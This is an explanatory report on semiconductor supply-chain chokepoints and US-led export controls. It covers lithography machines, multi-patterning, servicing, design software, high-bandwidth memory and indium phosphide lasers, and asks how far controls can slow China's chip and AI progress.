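# Semiconductor chokepoints and coordinated export controls: can they limit the spread of technology?

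## Making a chip, and what an export control does

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are electrically controlled switches wired together to calculate or store data. Phones, cars, missiles and data centres all depend on chips. No country makes the most advanced chips alone. Production is spread across firms in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and for some steps only one or two companies in the world sell what a chipmaker needs. Such an input is called a chokepoint, meaning that one country or a close coalition dominates its supply, many products need it, and buyers cannot soon replace it.

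Governments that hold a chokepoint can use export controls to restrict who gets the input. These rules forbid selling an item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use, or they require a government licence for the sale. Since 2018 the United States has tightened its controls to keep advanced chipmaking and AI computing from China, and some allies have adopted similar but less extensive rules. To work, the controls must limit technology diffusion, which means new countries or firms gaining the ability to make or use a technology.

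The declared aim of the controls is to restrict chips that could help China develop "military systems powered by artificial intelligence", in the words of GAO, the US Congress's audit office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), they are also meant to slow China's progress in chips, computing and AI more broadly. The main objection is that controls reduce American firms' sales and push China to supply itself sooner. The US chip industry association told the government in 2025 that customers were moving to non-American suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025). NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI processors, says in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that being shut out of China's data centres helped its competitors build larger customer bases. Both have revenue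 at stake, so their claims should be checked, but not dismissed for that reason alone.

### One processor, from design to data centre

NVIDIA (2026) announced in May 2026 that its AI processor Rubin was moving into full production. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production*. NVIDIA designs Rubin but owns no factory that could make it, so the industry calls NVIDIA a "fabless" company. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips.

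Nobody can place billions of transistors by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the circuits and check them before manufacture. The finished design becomes a set of masks, each holding the pattern for one layer of the chip.

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The wafer then goes through a cycle of steps that Li describes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (2023). One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine then shines light through the mask to print the pattern in the resist. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use it. A developing bath washes away the resist that the light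 has loosened, and etching removes the film this uncovers. At some stages, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

The cycle then repeats for the next layer. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometres, and the whole process can take up to four months, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. EUV machines print only the most critical layers and older deep-ultraviolet machines print the rest, so even the most advanced factory needs both.

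The leading suppliers at each step, mostly as they appear in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), an industry survey on the website of Taiwan's diplomatic missions, are these:

| Step | Leading country | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | NVIDIA, AMD |
| Design software | United States | Synopsys, Cadence |
| Silicon wafers | Japan | Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumco |
| Deposition machines | United States | Applied Materials |
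| Photoresist | Japan | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | ASML |
| Etching machines | United States | Lam Research |
| Ion implantation machines | United States | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Measuring and inspection machines | United States | KLA |
| Manufacture of the processor | Taiwan | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC, SPIL |
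| Server assembly | Taiwan | Foxconn, Quanta |
| Data-centre operation | United States | Microsoft, Google |

A company can lead a step in production without holding a chokepoint. Foxconn leads server assembly, but if it stopped, NVIDIA could turn to a dozen other firms, at some cost and delay. ASML does hold a chokepoint, because no other firm could supply EUV machines if ASML stopped selling them.

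Chipmaking equipment means the machines that print, etch, deposit, clean and measure. American firms took 43.7% of the revenue of the ten largest equipment makers in the third quarter of 2025, Dutch firms 27.7%, Japanese firms 24.1% and the one Chinese firm on the list 4.4%. No single government therefore controls all the equipment, and the American, Dutch and Japanese governments have to agree if they want to withhold it.

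Chip manufacturing is most concentrated in the newest technology, while China makes ordinary chips in very large numbers. In 2022 China had the largest share of installed capacity for chips of every kind, at 24%, ahead of Taiwan at 18%. But TSMC took 72.3% of the world's foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the most advanced manufacturing.

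Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node and has a name such as 7 nm or 3 nm. Newer nodes have smaller numbers and produce denser chips. The number was once related to a length on the chip, but no particular part of a "3 nm" chip now measures three nanometres. The AI processors that Epoch AI surveyed for 2025 were made on nodes between 5 and 3 nm.

A chipmaker with the right machines can still produce many defective chips. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each step leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, about 61% survive to the end. If each step leaves 99.5% unharmed, only 8% do. (Real defects are not this independent, so these figures are only illustrative.) A wafer costs much the same to process whatever its yield, so each working chip costs four times as much at a yield of 20% as at 80%. Much of TSMC's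 expertise is in keeping those small losses down, and a newcomer with identical machines would lack it.

After testing, a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, and the good ones go to packaging. An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so the packager mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's method is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). In Epoch AI's reconstruction of the timetable, the foundry makes the processor roughly 16 weeks before shipment, and packaging follows about 8 weeks later.

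Packaging and memory limited the number of AI chips made in 2025 more than the supply of advanced wafers did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. The scarcest input can change within a few years, so an export control may target an input that is no longer the main constraint.

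Assemblers such as Foxconn then build the packaged processors into racks, each holding dozens of them along with cooling and networking. NVIDIA says more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries help produce its Rubin generation, and racks were already running at Microsoft, Google, Oracle and other cloud operators during 2026. Once a rack is running, customers can rent its computing power from anywhere, including countries to which the chips cannot legally be exported.

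### Four ways to control a sale

*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes four basic ways in which American rules define what they restrict.

A control by item describes a product in technical terms and requires a licence for anything that fits the description. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, wrote such a description for high-performance chips, and it covered NVIDIA's A100 and H100 processors.

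A control by buyer restricts sales to named organisations. BIS names them on its Entity List, which includes the Chinese electronics company Huawei. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled items to Huawei, including some that other Chinese firms can buy without one.

A control by use requires a licence for an otherwise unrestricted product because of what the buyer will do with it. Since October 2022, this kind of control has applied to goods for producing advanced chips in China. For processors, BIS at first defined "advanced" as 16 nm or below. An exporter needs a licence to send a pump to a plant making such chips, even if the same pump could go to a Chinese carmaker without one.

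A control on services applies to the work people do, regardless of the goods involved. An American engineer needs a licence to help run an advanced chip plant in China even if none of the plant's machines are American.

BIS uses all four kinds of rule together because each has gaps. After the item rule restricted the A100, NVIDIA cut the speed of the link between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower version in China as the A800, until BIS revised the rule a year later. The buyer rule did not cover Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, because BIS did not list it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers. Rules on use depend on what the seller knows about the customer's factory. The rule on American engineers does not restrict Dutch or Japanese engineers; their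 own governments would have to do that. For goods, the foreign direct product rule partly closes this gap by extending US controls to some products made abroad with American technology.

A control's strictness also depends on how officials handle licence applications. If they refuse applications by default, a licence requirement amounts to a ban. They can also loosen a requirement without changing its text. For example, in April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and in August the government began granting some licences.

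### Four results a control might have

People who ask whether export controls "work" often have different outcomes in mind. A control might stop a technology, delay it, limit its quantity or quality, or redirect effort into substitutes. It might also have no effect, if smugglers move the same goods through third countries or suppliers elsewhere take over the lost sales (backfilling).

*Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, by Coyne, the head of BIS's evaluation office, lists the bureau's questions for judging its own controls: whether legal trade ended, whether goods were smuggled or sent through other countries, what the adversary can now produce, and who else it can buy from. These questions are sensible, but a fall in trade could accompany any of the four results. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would go beyond trade figures by requiring a public report with numerical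 measures of how the chip controls have affected China's military, industry and AI, as well as American competitiveness, according to Congress.wiki's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026).

**Stopping** is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute. It means that the target country neither makes the technology nor obtains it for as long as the control lasts. The evidence would be that people try hard to make or obtain a controlled chip, yet engineers who take Chinese products apart never find one and investigators find no supply from outside. One domestic version in regular production would refute the claim, while a laboratory prototype should only reduce confidence that the country will remain without the technology.

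**Delay** is harder to show, because it needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway. China's chipmakers trailed Taiwan's before the controls began, so a gap today is weak evidence that the controls caused delay. Better evidence would be a company missing target dates it had published before the control, or its progress slowing when the control arrived while similar firms elsewhere kept their pace. Such evidence also takes time to appear. When BIS restricted cooling systems for quantum computers in late 2024, American exports to China in the nearest customs category fell by 31.8%. Coyne declined to count this as success because it was too early to judge and the category covered too many other goods.

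**Limiting quantity or quality** leaves the country with the technology, but with less of it or a worse version. Signs of this would include low yields, output that falls short of orders, chips that need more electricity for the same work, and rationing by officials or companies. Chinese 7 nm chips show why this effect needs to be distinguished from stopping production. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* reports that China was mass-producing them with older lithography machines by 2023, yet Chinese AI chips still trailed NVIDIA's H200 in 2026. If both claims are right, the machine controls failed to stop 7 nm production but may still have reduced the number of chips and their performance.

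**Redirecting effort** means that money, engineers and orders move to substitutes, as when chip plants install domestic machines and programmers rewrite their software for domestic processors. The strongest evidence of this would be buyers staying with a domestic product after a control loosens and the foreign one is available again. Something like this may have begun. In February 2026 the US government licensed NVIDIA to ship small numbers of H200s to particular Chinese customers, but when NVIDIA filed its annual report, it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. However, the Chinese government has been telling companies to buy domestic products, so customer preference is not the only possible explanation. China was also pursuing self-reliance already. In 2014, four years before the US began tightening controls, it published a plan to lead the world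 in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Attributing Chinese substitutes to the controls therefore requires showing that work on them went faster after the tightening than the plan was already driving it.

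## Lithography and other chipmaking machines

A country that wants to make its own advanced chips first needs the machines. Equipment accounts for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip plant, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), congressional testimony by a former White House official who wants tighter controls. Most kinds of machine are available from two or three large suppliers, but only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

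### How fine a line light can print

Light spreads as it passes through a lens, which blurs the image on the wafer and limits how close together the printed lines can be. Engineers calculate the limit with a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. It equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 stands for everything else that affects the image, such as the photoresist, the angle of the light and the corrections that engineers build into the mask. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives 0.25 as the lowest k1 that physics allows. With a k1 of 0.3, which is demanding but realistic, the two most advanced kinds of machine compare like this:

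- Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 nm / 1.35 = about 43 nm
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 = about 12 nm

"Immersion" refers to a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. Without the water, the numerical aperture could not exceed 1, as ASML explains in *Lenses & mirrors*.

Immersion machines are already close to the smallest half-pitch the formula allows. ASML rates one current model, the TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi, at 38 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27. Even at the physical limit of 0.25, it would print no finer than 36 nm. EUV machines have more room to improve. ASML's newest have a numerical aperture of 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to about 7 nm if k1 stays at 0.3.

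An immersion machine can make a "7 nm" chip because node names are not measurements, and the lines on such a chip can be much wider than 7 nm.

### Inside an EUV machine

No lamp or ordinary laser produces enough light at 13.5 nm, so ASML's machines make it by vaporising tin. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about a fiftieth of a millimetre across, through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only 1.4 millimetres apart.

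A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light. The plasma also scatters tin debris, which would soon ruin the mirror. A stream of hydrogen and oxygen turns the stray tin into gas and carries it off, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. Engineers still have to swap the collector for a clean one, typically after well over a year.

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light in a vacuum. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers and is so smooth that, by ASML's calculation, its highest bump would be one millimetre tall if the mirror were the size of Germany. Even so, each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, and less than 3% is left after ten reflections. This loss is one reason the source needs a powerful laser, which has an output of 30 kilowatts according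 to the trade fair World of Photonics.

The mask is also a mirror. It reflects the chip's pattern, and other mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. A moving table, called a stage, carries the wafer under the light in step with the mask. ASML's TWINSCAN NXE:3800E, built for 2 nm chips, has two stages, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. It handles about 220 wafers an hour. It adjusts its optics and stages for each wafer, partly because the light heats the mirrors, which distorts the image.

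### Why nobody else sells one

ASML designs and assembles these machines, but about 80% of the materials and parts come from outside suppliers, according to its *Strategic report*. The company has about 5,100 suppliers. Many parts have only one supplier each, because they are so specialised that paying two firms to make them would cost too much.

The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors. ASML tells investors in its annual report that if Zeiss stopped supplying them for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". The warning is credible because ASML has used Zeiss optics in every lithography system since the late 1980s. Another German firm, TRUMPF, makes the laser, for which it developed a special five-stage amplifier, as it describes in *Flashes of light in a vacuum*. ASML can increase its output only gradually, partly because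 it cannot quickly get more from these two suppliers, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML also has factories in Connecticut and California, and McGuire says its advanced machines need components that only American firms make.

A rival would therefore have to replace a network of firms as well as ASML. The parts also depend on one another. A mirror maker cannot prove that its mirrors last in production without a light source to test them with, and it has little reason to invest before there is a machine to put them in. Chipmakers also belong to the network because they find faults in the machines. By the end of 2025, ASML's customers had run more than 400,000 wafers through its newest type of EUV machine, which ASML does not expect to start supporting mass production until 2027.

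Taking a machine apart would reveal its 100,000 or more parts, but not how to make them. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and never fully write it down. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, are still in use, but the engineers who knew them best are retiring. To keep the machines running, ASML has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer some of its own work. Copying a far more complicated machine without ASML's experience would be harder.

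However, people can take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Dutch newspaper report that a former ASML employee who stole trade secrets now works for Huawei. A newcomer also knows that the tin method works, so it can skip many of the experiments that failed. Both advantages could shorten the work, though the newcomer would still need the mirrors.

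### Printing one layer in several passes

An immersion machine can print lines down to about 43 nm wide in one pass. A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer lines by splitting a layer between several masks, a technique called multi-patterning. For example, if a layer needs lines 22 nm wide with 22 nm gaps, the chipmaker can put every second line on one mask and the remaining lines on another. Each mask then has a half-pitch of 44 nm, which the machine can just print. The plant prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again and prints the second set in the gaps. A layer with a half-pitch of 15 nm would need three masks.

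The second set of lines has to line up with the first, and the accuracy with which it does so is called overlay. If the second set lands 3 nm too far to the right, each of its lines has a gap of 25 nm on the left and 19 nm on the right, and the chip may fail where a gap becomes too narrow. ASML's immersion machines had an overlay error of 3 nm in 2010. Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* describes a model with an error of 1 nm.

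Overlay also depends on how a plant uses its machines. ASML (2015) quoted 1.2 nm for an earlier version of the NXT:1980 when the same table in the same machine holds the wafer for both passes. For the current version, ASML quotes 2.5 nm between different machines. A plant can therefore improve its overlay by keeping each wafer on one machine, but then wafers may wait while other machines stand idle.

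Extra passes cost time and yield. Imagine a chip with ten layers that EUV can print in one pass each, while immersion DUV needs three passes for each layer:

| | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for ten layers | 10 | 30 |
| Chips that survive if each pass ruins 2% | 82% | 55% |
| Time at one day per pass | 10 days | 30 days |
| Wafers per hour in one pass | 220 | 330 |
| Finished layers per hour | 220 | 110 |

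The number of passes, the 2% and the one day are invented for the example, but the speeds come from ASML. The immersion machine is faster in a single pass but finishes only half as many layers. Each pass also needs its own coating, etching and measuring, so the plant has to buy more machines for those steps too.

Chipmakers can avoid some of the overlay problem with a method called self-aligned patterning. They print a line, deposit a thin film over it, and etch the film away everywhere except on the line's two sides. Then they remove the original line. Two finer lines remain, and their spacing depends on the thickness of the film instead of on a second exposure. Repeating the process gives four lines for every one printed. The method makes regular stripes, though, so the plant still needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

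Multi-patterning has gone further than ASML once suggested. ASML was promoting its EUV machines in 2013 when it claimed, in slides hosted by EUV Litho, that triple patterning had no "process window" for 10 nm chips. This meant that no usable range of settings would produce the chips correctly. Ten years later SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making 7 nm chips for Huawei without EUV. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that even ASML's older immersion machines can make such chips, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield.

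How advanced a chip a producer can make with immersion DUV depends heavily on how much it will spend and how many spoiled chips it will accept. The committee thinks that ASML's better immersion machines could make 5 nm chips and, in some cases, 3 nm chips. McGuire is less sure that China can reach 5 nm without EUV, and expects very low yields if it does. A government that subsidises its chipmakers may accept yields that would bankrupt a commercial firm, although it would still get fewer working chips from each machine.

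### Etching, deposition, coating and inspection

Multi-patterning shifts some of the work from the lithography machine to the deposition and etching machines. In self-aligned patterning, the deposition machine sets the width of the finest lines. The most precise deposition machines lay down film one layer of atoms at a time. The etching machine has to remove the right material and stop before it cuts into the layer beneath. It uses plasma, which can cut almost straight down, because a liquid would also eat sideways under the pattern.

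A coating machine, or "track", handles the photoresist before and after exposure. Measuring and inspection machines then check line widths and the overlay between layers, and detect defects. Optical machines are fast enough to check wafers during production. Electron-beam machines detect smaller defects but work more slowly, so ASML has built one with 25 beams, which it says is ten times as fast as a single-beam machine.

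Inspection is especially important to a newcomer because a plant uses it to find out what is ruining its chips. ASML says its 25-beam machine can reveal a problem up to a month and a half earlier than an electrical test at the end of production. A plant without good inspection machines would make more bad wafers before it found the cause.

The House committee estimates that five firms hold 80 to 85% of the whole market for chipmaking equipment. Three of them are American: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The others are Tokyo Electron from Japan and ASML. Between them, they compete in most kinds of machine:

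| Machine | Main suppliers | Their countries |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | United States, Japan |
| Measuring and inspection | KLA, Applied Materials, ASML | United States, Netherlands |

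McGuire goes further and puts the five firms' share of the market for measuring and inspection machines at 100%. Taken literally, that is too high, since the Japanese firms Lasertec and Hitachi High-Tech also sell such machines. But they too are from an allied country, so his larger point about dependence still holds.

A country's share of equipment revenue is a poor guide to how much it can withhold. American firms take the largest share, yet if the United States alone stopped selling etching machines, buyers could turn to Tokyo Electron, at least for many uses. The Netherlands has a smaller share, but nobody could replace its EUV machines if it stopped selling them. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts ASML's 2025 equipment revenue at $27.5 billion, only about a fifth of the $129 billion that Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026*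 gives for the whole market, though the two firms may count slightly differently. In lithography alone, the House committee puts ASML's share at about 83%.

ASML also sells few EUV machines. Its *Financial performance* lists 48 among the 327 lithography machines the company sold in 2025. With so few sales, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can keep track of every buyer. Etching and deposition machines sell in far larger numbers, and the same model may serve both an advanced plant and an ordinary one, so officials find it harder to tell which sales to stop.

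### Control over machines already delivered

About 95% of the lithography machines ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Machines kept this long need new parts, software and repairs, most of which come from the firm that built them. In 2025 service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion, a quarter of its sales. Governments may therefore still be able to restrict the upkeep of machines that have already been delivered.

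Chipmaking machines need spare parts to keep working. If a plant cannot get a new collector mirror, for example, its EUV machine will dim and eventually stop being useful. Software is just as necessary, because it uses measurements from finished wafers to correct the next exposures. ASML says its lithography machines could not print the small features of advanced chips without this software.

Upgrades can also weaken a control on new sales. In *DUV lithography systems*, ASML advertises packages that can bring any machine in its NXT immersion range up to the latest technology. If a rule covers only new machines, a customer might buy an older model legally and improve it later. To prevent that, the rule has to cover upgrades too.

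The American rule on engineers already works this way. McGuire reports that it led American firms to stop all maintenance at advanced chip plants in China, on site and remotely. Dutch and Japanese firms largely continued theirs, including at plants belonging to SMIC and Huawei. He believes China probably could not keep its immersion machines working without ASML's help, and that its production of advanced chips would decline if that help ended.

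This is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. SMIC's most advanced plant stayed open after losing American servicing, and McGuire says it then expanded and improved its yields. He credits allied machines and maintenance. He may well be right, but that means nobody has yet seen what happens when all foreign help stops. CSIS says Chinese chipmakers also bought so many machines and spare parts ahead of expected controls that they struggled to absorb them, and the House committee found that China bought 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. Some of these machines could supply parts for the rest. A gradual loss of output therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop.

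Servicing can also undermine export controls, because toolmakers' engineers teach customers how to get the most out of their machines. According to CSIS, before the American rules of October 2022 this help could include planning the factory and solving problems in advanced production. Industry sources told CSIS that some firms also did research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Ending service stops this teaching, but it also gives customers a strong reason to learn to do the repairs themselves, and once they can, the threat to withdraw service is much weaker.

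### How long a replacement would take

Market shares measure how much chipmakers depend on these firms today, but they are much less useful for predicting how long that dependence will last. A new supplier's share stays near zero until it has a working product, and may then grow quickly. According to the House committee, Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market rose from 1.3% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2023, with most of the growth outside lithography. Estimates of their share of sales within China in 2023 range from 9.6% to 15%. These figures average across all types of machine, so they can obscure differences in progress, such as a cleaning machine that is nearly ready to replace its foreign rival and a lithography machine that is far from ready.

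CSIS points to solar cells, where China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment that makes them. Some of that equipment resembles the machines that process silicon wafers for chips, and one Chinese company, Naura, makes both. But the United States put no export controls on solar equipment, which is also much simpler than chipmaking equipment, so the comparison can't show when China might catch up in lithography or other chipmaking machines.

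ASML's chief executive has estimated that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. He knows the technology well, but he also has a business interest in a long estimate, because it reassures investors and makes selling older machines to China look less risky.

ASML introduced its present range of EUV machines in 2013 and took five years to ship the first one meant for mass production, even though it already had Zeiss and TRUMPF as suppliers and some of the world's best chipmakers as customers. A Chinese firm could learn from ASML's example but would have to develop its suppliers at the same time, so even a working prototype would probably be years away from regular production.

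In 2015 China's planners set targets of producing a domestic immersion machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. In October 2025 the House committee found that China had not yet produced a commercially viable machine of either kind. The missed 2025 target is more direct evidence of how hard these machines are to build than any market share, although the target may have been too optimistic from the start.

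## Design software, memory, photonic parts and materials

Building a rival to ASML would take many years, but chipmakers and data centres also depend on inputs that are easier to copy, and on some that come from China. Governments have already restricted several of these inputs, so there is some evidence of how long buyers can manage without them.

### Design software

The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German company Siemens sell about three quarters of the world's EDA software. Siemens entered the business by buying an American firm, Mentor Graphics, in 2017, and US export rules still apply to its products.

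An engineer describes what a circuit should do in a language that resembles computer code. Design software turns this description into logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them. It then checks that signals arrive on time. In a chip running at 3 gigahertz, a signal has a third of a nanosecond to get from one storage point to the next, and a single path that takes longer can make the chip miscalculate. Finally, other programs check that the factory can print the pattern.

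All of these programs need detailed information about the factory. A foundry supplies it in a process design kit, a set of files describing how its transistors behave and how close together its wires may run. Each process node has its own kit. TSMC works on the files with the big software companies years before a node enters production and tests their programs against its own measurements. A new software company may therefore write an excellent program and still be unable to use it for a TSMC chip. New foundries also need a kit before customers can design chips for them. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that hopes to make 2 nm chips, is now working with customers through its own design kit, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics.

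In late May 2025 BIS told the three software companies that they needed licences to sell to China, and they stopped sales and support there. BIS imposed the requirement while China was holding up exports of rare earths, and withdrew it in early July after the American and Chinese governments agreed to ease both restrictions.

The restriction lasted about six weeks, which is too short to show whether China can design chips without this software. An advanced chip takes a year or more to design, and Chinese engineers could keep running the programs already on their computers until their licence keys expired. They immediately lost technical support, updates and the ability to buy new software. Even a severe effect on Chinese design would have appeared only later, as chips that arrived late or never went to the foundry. That September, Synopsys told investors that the restriction had disrupted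 the start of new designs in China, but it was explaining disappointing results and blamed other problems too.

Huawei's experience is more informative because it lasted longer. The American software companies stopped supplying it in 2019, after BIS put it on the Entity List, yet in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor of its own design. It may have used old copies of American programs, Chinese replacements or both. Software is easier to copy and keep than a lithography machine, so customers can continue to use what they have after a ban on sales. But old copies become less useful with each new process node because they were not written for its design kit.

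Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nm and above, which is several generations behind the leading edge. Empyrean, the largest Chinese design software company, has a complete set of programs for display panels and for analogue chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio waves. Its programs for large digital chips, the kind AI needs, still have gaps. Empyrean's revenue in 2024 was about $170 million, against $6.1 billion for Synopsys, so it has far less to spend on closing those gaps. It can get design kits from SMIC and other Chinese foundries, but foreign foundries have had less reason to share theirs since BIS added Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024.

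Chinese design software is therefore likely to improve fastest for chips that Chinese foundries can make. If SMIC remains several nodes behind TSMC, many Chinese designers may need only software written for SMIC's nodes.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is faster than ordinary memory because it uses many connections at once. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections. Each carries 8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 2,000 gigabytes per second, roughly 40 times as much as a typical memory module in a desktop computer.

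To build a stack, a memory maker grinds finished memory chips until they are thinner than a human hair, etches thousands of holes through each one and fills the holes with copper. It then stacks the chips, often 12 high, so that the copper columns line up. A chip at the bottom controls the flow of data between the stack and the processor. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving the process, 89% of the stacks work, but at 95% only 54% do. Each failed stack also wastes good memory chips.

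Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM in large quantities for the leading AI processors. SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025. Samsung had been the world's largest memory maker for three decades, yet it took well over a year to get NVIDIA's approval for its 12-layer HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. That delay suggests how hard it would be for a company with less experience and without the best equipment to make HBM for these processors.

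The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024 and used the foreign direct product rule to cover Korean-made memory. Chinese companies, including Huawei, had stockpiled Samsung's HBM ahead of the restrictions, so the effect depended on how long those stocks lasted. Chinese memory makers are also developing their own HBM. HBM can also reach China on finished processors, since each H200 that the US government licenses for a Chinese customer carries six stacks of it.

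Suppliers lose little revenue from this control during the present shortage, because a Korean company that cannot sell an HBM stack to Huawei can sell it to someone else. HBM was sold out for all of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. An investor newsletter, Nexus Finance's *The Laser Ceiling*, cites a trade-press report that all three makers had sold their 2027 output by the summer of 2026 and that customers were getting 60 to 70% of what they had asked for. In a glut, the Korean company would lose the sale, and the Korean government would probably hear more complaints about the American rule.

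### Why data centres need indium phosphide

Processors in a data centre must exchange data with thousands of others. Copper wires work well over a metre or two, but they lose more of the signal as speeds and distances grow, so longer links send light through glass fibre. An optical transceiver at each end of the fibre converts electrical signals into light and back again. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) puts the number of transceivers needed for a single cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 processors at nearly 18,500.

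The light has to come from a laser, and silicon makes a very poor laser. When an electron in a semiconductor drops from a higher band of energies to a lower one, it gives up an amount of energy called the bandgap. In indium phosphide (InP), the electron can release that energy as a particle of light. In silicon, the electron must also change its momentum, and light carries away almost none, so a vibration of the crystal has to take up the momentum at the same moment. This happens so rarely that nearly all the energy turns into heat.

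The bandgap also sets the colour of the light:

wavelength in nanometres = 1,240 / bandgap in electronvolts

Pure InP has a bandgap of 1.34 electronvolts, so it emits light at about 925 nm. Optical fibre works best at 1,310 and 1,550 nm, which require a laser with a bandgap of about 0.95 or 0.80 electronvolts. Manufacturers get this by growing thin layers of alloys of indium, phosphorus, gallium and arsenic on an InP wafer. The atomic spacing of these alloys matches that of InP but not silicon, so the layers grow with few defects on an InP wafer.

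Transceivers use InP in two main ways. In the older design, a single InP chip called an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) contains both the laser and a modulator, which switches the light on and off to encode the data. In the newer design, silicon photonics, a simpler InP laser shines steadily and a silicon chip modulates the light. Takahashi (2026) notes in *Shifting supply chains in the era of photonics* that nearly all silicon photonics devices still contain an InP laser.

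The next design will not remove this bottleneck either. NVIDIA and others are moving the optics from separate modules to right beside the switch chip, which saves power. The chip gets too hot for a laser, so the laser stays at the edge of the box and must send its light further. Takahashi says this requires lasers of about 300 milliwatts, compared with 70 in today's silicon photonics, and only a handful of companies can make the more powerful ones. NVIDIA advertises that its new switches need a quarter as many lasers. Even if that is right, the number of connections is growing so fast that total demand for lasers could still rise.

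### Who supplies the lasers and modules

An InP laser passes through several countries on its way to a data centre. China refines most of the indium, and other firms turn it into polished wafers called substrates. Laser makers grow the light-emitting layers on these and cut them into chips. Module makers then combine the lasers with other parts, including a digital signal processor that cleans up the signal. The leading suppliers, drawn largely from Reuters' *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* and from Vallo, in *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, are these:

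| Stage | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|
| Refined indium | China, with about 69% of world output in 2025 |
| InP substrates | AXT (an American firm with plants in China), Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals (Japan) |
| Lasers | Coherent, Lumentum, Broadcom (United States); Mitsubishi, Sumitomo (Japan) |
| Signal processors | Marvell, Broadcom (United States) |
| Finished transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink (China); Coherent (United States) |

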